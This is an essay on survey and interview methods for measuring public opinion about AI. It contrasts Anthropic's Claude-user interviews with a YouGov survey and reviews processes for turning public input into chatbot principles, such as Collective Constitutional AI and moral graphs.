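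For the survey, which Anthropic (2026) calls the Public Record, the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 US residents aged 16 or over from its online panel in November and December. Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population on state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity, and reports a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. The survey is a much better guide to American opinion than the interviews, though weighting can't correct for every difference between people who join an online panel and people who don't.

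| | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Claude users who accepted an invitation | Members of a US panel, weighted to match the population |
| Hopes | An open question, with one category per person | The top three from a list of 17 |
| Fears | An open question, with as many categories as applied | Any of 20 listed harms, each rated on a five-point scale of worry |
| Who chose the categories for each answer | Claude | The respondents |

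### What the two studies found

The interviewees' most common concern was unreliability, such as false answers that sound confident. In the survey, the top concern was job loss, nationally and in every state.

| Subject | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Not among the five most common fears |
| Jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16.3% | 56% |
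| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |
| Curing disease | Part of "societal transformation", the main wish of 9.4% | In the top three hopes of 48% |

The percentages are far apart, but jobs, thinking for oneself and misinformation rank in the same order in both studies. Three concerns would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that the interviews rank concerns correctly. Both studies also found more concern about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control.

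Unreliability could be missing from the survey's leading fears because fewer people chose it or because the list had no such item.

### Why the figures for jobs differ

The gap between the survey and the interviews on jobs is 42 percentage points. Country explains little of it, since 24.6% of interviewees in North America raised the subject, only two points more than in the world as a whole. Experience with AI explains more. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. That still leaves a 29-point gap between Americans who use AI daily at work and North Americans who talked to Claude.

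Question format probably explains most of the rest. Survey respondents saw job loss on a list, and Anthropic counted them as worried if they rated their worry at 2 or more out of 5. Interviewees had to think of job loss themselves. They also answered a narrower question about how AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", after describing what they wanted AI to do for them. Someone who had just said they wanted AI to help with email might think of unreliable software before unemployment.

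The list also produced more worries per person. Interviewees voiced 2.3 concerns on average. In the survey, at least a quarter of respondents worried about each of the 20 harms, so the average respondent must have had about six worries or more:

$$0.64+0.56+0.52+17\times0.25=5.97$$

Jobs therefore made up about 10% of concerns in the interviews (0.223 / 2.3) and at most 11% of those in the survey (0.64 / 5.97). By this measure, the share of concerns that were about jobs was at most slightly larger in the survey than in the interviews, and may have been smaller.

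Claude users who agree to an interview could also be unusually relaxed about jobs. But if format had no effect, only about 25% of the North Americans among them would have flagged job loss on the survey's list. Even in Mississippi, the least worried state, 57% did. People who used AI every day for both work and personal life were less worried than the public about every harm, so the share among some keen users may be below 54%, but it would have to be far lower to reach 25%. The interviews also don't suggest that people worry less when they get more out of AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that among people whose work AI had not slowed down, those with the largest speedups were the most likely to feel that their own jobs were at risk.

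Coding errors are also unlikely to explain the gap. If 54% of the North American interviewees had mentioned worries about jobs, Claude would have had to miss more than half of them to arrive at 24.6%. By comparison, the language models in Britain's CAT tool found about 90% of the themes that human coders had assigned.

Later interviews by YouGov help to separate the effect of the question from the effect of who answered it. In April 2026, an AI interviewer asked 1,184 members of YouGov's US panel what they wanted to say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Work and the economy came up in 29% of the interviews. In the British version, 31% of 1,263 people raised the subject. The American figure is close to Anthropic's 25% and less than half of the survey's 64%, even though the participants came from a polling panel rather than from Claude's users. The comparison is imperfect because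 YouGov describes the sample as "not nationally representative" and its members had opted in to chatting with an AI interviewer.

Open questions can also change which concern comes first, even in samples meant to represent the public. For Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 5,023 US adults rated AI's risks and benefits and gave the main reason in their own words. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that those who rated AI negatively most often said it erodes human abilities and connections. In another US poll, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), people's main reason for calling AI unsafe was inaccurate output. That resembles the interviewees' leading concern, so Claude users aren't the only people who worry about unreliability. The wording probably mattered here too, since people answer a question about safety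 differently from one about society.

The clearest evidence on how question format affects answers comes from an experiment on another subject. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those asked without a list. The two groups were otherwise alike, so the list caused the difference.

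Nobody has run that experiment on worries about AI and jobs, so the 29-point gap is only a rough estimate of the effect of format, and it may also reflect other differences between Claude's interviewees and the survey's respondents. Anthropic could measure the effect of format by showing the survey's list to a random half of its next interviewees.

### Where the choice of people matters more

Who answers probably affects the results on overall attitudes to AI more than format does, although format seems to matter more for how many people worry about jobs. Claude rated the sentiment of each interview, and 67% were positive, with no country below 60%. Civiqs found that 35% of Americans considered AI a good thing and 44% a bad thing. It also found that the most frequent users, a fairly small group, had highly positive opinions, and a study of Claude users draws heavily on people like them. Anthropic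 acknowledges that asking for hopes first could also have led people to dwell on the positive.

YouGov's survey and interview results differed in a similar way. Two weeks before its AI interviews, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens to choose words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". In the interviews, the most common theme was AI's usefulness in everyday life. It came up in 63% of interviews and was one of only two themes with a positive tone. YouGov presented the interview results as what Americans "really think". But the opening message suggested talking about experiences of using AI and what people would like it to do for them, and people who dislike AI had good reason to avoid the interview.

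Heavy AI users hold similar views to the public on some questions but not others. In the Public Record survey, 74% of people who used AI daily for both work and personal life wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. But these heavy users were much less likely than respondents overall to want AI development slowed or stopped. An analyst who had comments only from heavy users could have described public opinion fairly well on government involvement and badly on slowing development, without being able to tell which description was accurate.

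### Why so few interviewees wished for cures

Nearly half of Americans put curing disease among their top three hopes for AI, but only 9.4% of interviewees had societal transformation as their main wish. Part of this difference arises because the survey counted three choices per person, while the interviews counted one category per person. The survey percentages therefore add up to 300% rather than 100%, so an item that 48% of people chose accounts for 16% of the choices. Someone who wanted both a cure for cancer and more free time could be counted for both in the survey but only one in the interviews.

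The interview question also pointed people towards their own lives. Anthropic reports the wording as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" One participant published their whole conversation as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The interviewer first asked what they had last used a chatbot for, then what they would choose if AI could help them "with anything in your life". They chose research, organizing and planning. People can answer that question with a chore even if they also hope that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease.

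The follow-up questions could then change the answer. The interviewer asked this participant what having AI do those tasks would "free you up to actually do". Anthropic reports that many people began with productivity and, when asked what lay behind it, described time with their families. That may well be their deeper wish, but asking what AI would free people to do also encourages answers about free time. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) note in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that Anthropic did not specify the prompts it used to produce follow-up questions, and one transcript can't show how often the interviewer phrased questions this way.

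The categories also split up some of the health wishes. A wish for AI to cure diseases went under societal transformation, while a wish for help with one's own physical health went under personal transformation. About 1% of all interviewees wanted help with their own physical health.

### Several figures from the same interviews

The interview figures depend on the coding rule. Claude classified 26.7% of people as concerned about unreliability, based on their answers to the question about concerns. In another part of the study, Claude looked for substantive discussion of the problem anywhere in the interview and found it in 37%. The figure for jobs fell from 22.3% under the first rule to 18% under the second, probably because the second covered economic displacement but not broader worries such as inequality. Unreliability therefore leads jobs by 4 points under the first rule and by 19 under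 the second.

In the published transcript, the participant answered the question about concerns by describing tools that require too little of their users. At the end, when the interviewer asked if there was anything else, they described a chatbot that had made a period of stress and illness worse. A classifier given only the answer about concerns would have missed this.

*Compacting* quotes the appendix as saying that Anthropic used "hand-validated" classifiers. *What do you want from AI?*, another essay on the study, cites the appendix's figures that 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. These figures measure how often people answered the questions. Showing that Claude put the answers in the right categories would require error rates for each category, measured against human coders.

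Anthropic gave more detail about an earlier study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations. It tested its definitions on a public set of conversations and revised them until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. But raw agreement can make a classifier look more accurate than it is when only 22% of people raise a concern.

### Whether text follows changes in opinion

Comments could still be useful for following trends if the views in them change along with public opinion. O'Connor and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *From Tweets to Polls* (2010) by counting positive and negative words in tweets from 2008 and 2009. The balance of these words in tweets containing "jobs" followed US consumer confidence, and the balance in tweets about Barack Obama followed his approval rating as president. Some correlations were as high as 0.8, but the same method failed to follow the polls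 for the 2008 election.

The early successes did not hold up well. *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* (Conrad et al., 2021) found that the link between tweets about jobs and consumer confidence broke down in later years. *Who's Tweeting About the President?* (Pasek et al., 2020) found that tweets and approval ratings showed similar trends over the long term but very different ones over shorter periods.

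Attempts to predict elections from tweets had worse problems. Tumasjan and colleagues (2010) reported that each party's share of tweets came close to its share of the vote in Germany's 2009 election. Jungherr and colleagues (2012) replied that the count had included only parties already in parliament. If it had included the Pirate Party, a small party with many supporters online, the same method would have put that party first with about 35% of mentions, although it won only 2% of the vote. In *No, You Cannot Predict Elections with Twitter*, Gayo-Avello (2012) added that most of the published predictions had appeared after the election, when researchers could choose a method that fit the result.

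Researchers can check comments about AI against a survey that repeats its questions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans the same core questions about AI in early 2026 and in June and July, and it reports the answers separately for people who use AI more and less. An analyst who sees concern rising on a forum of AI users could check whether it also rose among AI users in the survey. But each wave included about 1,300 people, so only large changes within such a group would be distinguishable from chance.

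### What surveys miss

A list of answers limits what people can say. In Pew's 2008 experiment, 43% of voters who had no list named an issue that wasn't among its five options, compared with 8% of voters who saw the list. Text is better at capturing these unlisted answers. Of the people Claude interviewed, 11.7% complained that AI was too restricted and 10.8% that it was too quick to agree with them. Both complaints would matter to chatbot designers, but a survey about AI's effects on society could easily omit them.

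Ticking "job loss" on a survey also doesn't show what the person has in mind. One software developer in the interviews worried that AI would replace junior staff. Another said that since AI arrived, project managers had been handing out harder and harder tasks. A survey item about job loss wouldn't record the second developer's problem.

Interviews can also separate what people have experienced from what they expect. Most of the 37% who discussed unreliability had experienced it themselves, while most of the 18% who discussed economic displacement were expecting it. A survey can make the same distinction if it includes the right questions. The Public Record survey asked how disruptive it would be if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of the people who worried about depending on AI expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry.

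Surveys with simple lists also give the same weight to a passing worry and a deep one. In YouGov's American interviews, 20% of people raised long-term risks to humanity, but they returned to them about six times each. More people mentioned jobs, though YouGov's analysts thought many of them had little to add. A rating scale captures some of this difference, but Anthropic's headline figures group everyone who rated their worry from 2 to 5.

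People may tell an AI interviewer things they would keep from a person. According to the appendix quoted in *Compacting*, interviewees were unexpectedly candid about grief, money and mental health, which Anthropic attributes partly to the lack of a human listener. Cotter and colleagues doubt that software can replace the shared experience that makes some people comfortable enough to talk. A commenter on *What do you want from AI?* objected that people had also given intensely personal answers in large studies the commenter had run inside products, which used plain open questions and no chatbot.

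Anthropic says in its report on the interviews' economic findings that the figures depend on what people "happen to mention" and that structured surveys should confirm them. The developer's complaint about harder tasks would be a good item for the next survey, which could show how many other people have the same problem.

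## From themes to rules for an AI system

A survey can show how many people share a concern, but a developer still has to decide what an AI model should do about it. To turn a list of themes into an alignment target, the developer has to specify a direction for each instruction, such as more or less friendliness, and when it applies. The target also needs a way to settle conflicts between instructions and a reason why these people's views should count.

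Besides legitimacy and robustness, Klingefjord and colleagues want a target to be detailed enough to guide behaviour in a particular situation, to apply to situations nobody has considered, and to improve as more people take part. They also want it to be auditable, so that a user who dislikes a response can trace it to the values behind it. A theme called "privacy" is too vague to guide any particular response, so it can't meet most of these criteria.

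### What alignment researchers mean by values

Researchers who try to align AI with human values often don't say what they mean by values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on the subject from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe values, and 91% don't specify which group's values they mean. In 82%, researchers use preferences as a stand-in for values. Typically, people or language models choose the better of two responses, and researchers use those choices to train or test a model.

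A choice between two replies shows which one a person prefers, but not why. Someone who picks a warm reply over a cold one may want a chatbot that acts like a friend, or may have noticed a mistake in the cold one.

The percentages are rough. The reviewers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but the average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.22. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relies on preferences or principles, with a kappa of 0.47, which is low partly because most of the papers rely on preferences. The sample also favours papers that rely on preferences, because the reviewers chose from papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback. The review is therefore better evidence about this popular line of research than about alignment research as a whole.

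### Three rules from one theme

Suppose a topic model finds a large theme about human-like behaviour in chatbots. A developer could use it to justify any of these invented rules:

| Rule | A user asks for a recipe | A lonely adult asks the chatbot to be a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Never act like a friend | Gives the recipe politely | Declines politely |
| Act like a friend unless the user objects | Gives the recipe and chats about the user's day | Agrees |
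| Act like a friend only if an adult asks | Gives the recipe politely | Agrees |

No two of these rules lead to the same behaviour in both situations. The writer of the sample comment, who wants a polite chatbot that doesn't pretend to be a friend, would reject the second rule but might accept either of the others. Counting supporters and opponents helps only a little. More PRISM respondents requested human-likeness than rejected it, but the survey didn't ask either side about these situations. To choose a rule, the developer would also need to know:

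- what people mean by human-like, which could be a warm tone, a claim to have feelings or a claim to be human;
- what they want by default and what they want only on request;
- whether the rule should change for children or people in distress;
- what should give way when a friendly answer would be less honest, for example when a user asks an AI friend to judge a bad business plan;
- whether the views of people who use AI companions should count for more than other people's.

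Several research teams have tried to collect such information directly from people instead of inferring it from comments.

### Voting on statements

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The project built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model compares responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the comparisons become training data.

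The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool for group discussion. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

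Polis divides participants into opinion groups with k-means, the algorithm that some analysts use to cluster comments. Here it clusters people by their votes, so two people who write about the same subject but disagree can end up in different groups. It found two groups, one with about 65% of the participants. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

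This measure multiplies together the proportion of each group $g$ that agrees with the statement. Suppose two statements each have 86% support overall. Everyone in the larger group but only 60% of the smaller group supports the first, while 86% of each group supports the second. The first scores 1 × 0.60 = 0.60 and the second scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74.

The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would have made it into the constitution. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had as many, partly to make training more likely to work. They didn't choose 0.723 as a standard of public agreement.

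They merged similar statements so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight, whereas repetition increases a topic's share. They then reworded the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects the smaller opinion group from statements that most of its members reject, but that group can't add a principle that the larger group dislikes. A minority too small to form its own group doesn't have this protection.

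Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
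| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

Elo points come from people's choices between two models' responses, and a two-point gap is far too small to matter. A similar test of harmlessness found a gap of 22 points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of the comparisons. The paper uses both "harmlessness" and "harmfulness" for this measure, so it isn't clear which model did better.

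In a test based on opinion surveys, the publicly guided model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions, which would be consistent with the public's principles on impartiality. People with strong political views can still want a chatbot not to share political opinions, so a model that follows their rules may give answers less like their own.

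These tests don't show how well the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied this. The principles can also be too vague to test. For example, "Choose the response that is most friendly" could support any of the three rules about acting like a friend, depending on what "friendly" means. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

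### Judging particular responses

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from specific situations instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each request, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The biggest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

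The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it seems. Developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's even without the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a language model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part.

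Staff then reviewed the proposals. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidance on political content. It didn't adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular audiences, although participants supported them. Participants had judged single responses, and OpenAI says its reviewers also considered risks that can't be seen that way, such as large-scale manipulation.

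A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used criteria that participants had rated or written for each request. A rating of 10 means the response should definitely do what the criterion describes, and −10 means it should definitely avoid it. Each rating therefore records whether a participant wants something, how strongly, and for which request. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, including criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

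A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. It is easier to use as instructions, but Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the biases of participants' dominant views. The full version's scoring also favours criteria that many people rated, because it multiplies the average rating by the fourth root of the number of raters. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Each criterion that a participant wrote was rated only by that participant, so it counts for less than one with the same average that the researchers suggested.

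In a test of the criteria, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. Scores based on the criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two responses a little over 60% of the time, and matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues object to choosing values by popularity, because people live in different circumstances and learn from experience. Their alternative, the moral graph, records which values people consider wiser in which situations. They tested it with 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, in three steps:

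1. Each person chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider and wrote a "values card" listing what a person with that value pays attention to.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser.
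3. If most participants agreed, the researchers added a link from the first value to the second, along with the situation in which it applied.

PageRank, an algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, then found the leading values. Support passes along the links, so if people think A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, some of B's support reaches D. In the abortion scenario, the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank results as more people's judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

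The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. For the theme about human-like behaviour, such a graph might show that people prefer a warm reply to someone who is grieving but a plain answer to someone who wants a recipe. It could also contain a value that balances the two, such as offering comfort without pretending to be human. The researchers left out the roughly 4% of cases where they couldn't resolve a conflict.

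About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. Participants also rated the process higher on legitimacy than similar groups rated two Polis discussions. But these ratings concern the process and the graph, and nobody had yet trained a model on the graph. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, which could have swayed people's judgments.

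Participants endorsed 38.2% of the values cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues take the similar rates as evidence that the values apply to new situations. They could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about a child's homework.

### From clusters to principles

One method does turn clusters of text into principles, but it starts with people's choices between responses, not with comments. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from these choices to a short constitution that could explain them:

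1. A language model looks at each choice and suggests principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An encoder turns the principles into embeddings, and k-means groups similar ones.
3. The program keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the original choices.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to predict the choices or are relevant to less than 10% of them, then keeps the most useful ones.

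The researchers tested whether a language model could use the constitution to predict choices that weren't used to create it. On one dataset, GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices people made, and a constitution didn't improve its predictions, so the researchers reversed every choice. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. In a larger test, the figures were 34% and 61%.

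This success depended more on testing and filtering than on clustering. Leaving out the testing and filtering made the results worse on every dataset, while leaving out the steps that merge similar principles had mixed effects. A topic model has no equivalent of that testing, because comments don't usually come with a record of what their writers chose.

A principle can predict people's choices without describing what they value. One that favours "overly lengthy" responses matched 57% of relevant choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models, and 58% in PRISM, but hardly anyone would vote for a rule requiring chatbots to give overly long answers. The choice of dataset could also reverse a rule, since a principle that favours neutrality over information matched 58% of relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions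 may explain the same choices equally well, and that none of them proves why people made those choices.

| Process | What people provide | How it handles conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | General statements and votes | Leaves them to the model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings of responses, with reasons | Leaves the final decision to staff |
| Moral graph | Values for a situation, and judgments of which is wiser | Looks for a value that balances both sides |
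| Inverse Constitutional AI | Choices between responses | Leaves them to the model that applies the principles |

### What a topic model can add

Topic models can help these processes find issues to ask about. OpenAI chose its requests in advance, so participants could not raise a problem that none of the requests involved. An analyst could run a topic model on public comments first and write requests about the situations it finds, including those in small topics and outliers.

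Topics can also help analysts draft statements for people to vote on. In early trials of Collective Constitutional AI, participants who were given no examples were often confused and proposed rules outside the project's scope. The researchers therefore wrote 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Starting statements based on public comments would depend less on the company's ideas. For the theme about human-like behaviour, an analyst could read comments on each side, draft the three rules in the earlier table and put all three to a vote.

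Once a draft constitution exists, an analyst can embed its principles together with the comments and look for topics with no principle nearby. This could reveal, for example, that the draft doesn't cover chatbots that remember old conversations. But it can't show that a principle is right, because the comments near it may be objections to it. Some missing requests also don't belong in a constitution. Huang and colleagues removed the statement that an AI should be up to date with current events, since a model can't learn the news from a principle.

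### Public input and public mandates

The case for using imperfect public input is that otherwise the developer's staff will choose the rules alone, and they are also unrepresentative and a much smaller group. In Collective Constitutional AI, the public asked for responses that suit people with disabilities, while Anthropic's constitution had no specific focus on accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in every category, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the unexplained choices of paid raters.

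The case against is that a poor process can make a company's decisions seem more legitimate than they are. People who object to a rule then appear to oppose the public instead of the company, and governments may see less need for outside checks. Smart and colleagues criticize the attitude that "doing anything is better than nothing", because narrow methods can make matters worse. They report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed Constitutional AI aligned the models with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach. That example doesn't involve public input, but a claim that the public had chosen the values could be even more persuasive.

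These arguments are compatible, because one is about using public input and the other is about how companies describe it. Huang and colleagues avoid claiming that their participants represent the will of the US public. Anthropic says that its user interviews inform how it builds Claude, which is also far from claiming a mandate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* goes further and says that mechanisms such as collective alignment "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That is a strong claim for a process in which about 1,000 people gave their views and the company decided how to use them.

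OpenAI did publish the data and explain why it hadn't adopted some proposals, so outsiders can challenge its decisions. But it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It could have done so fairly easily, since 685 participants later returned for the follow-up study.
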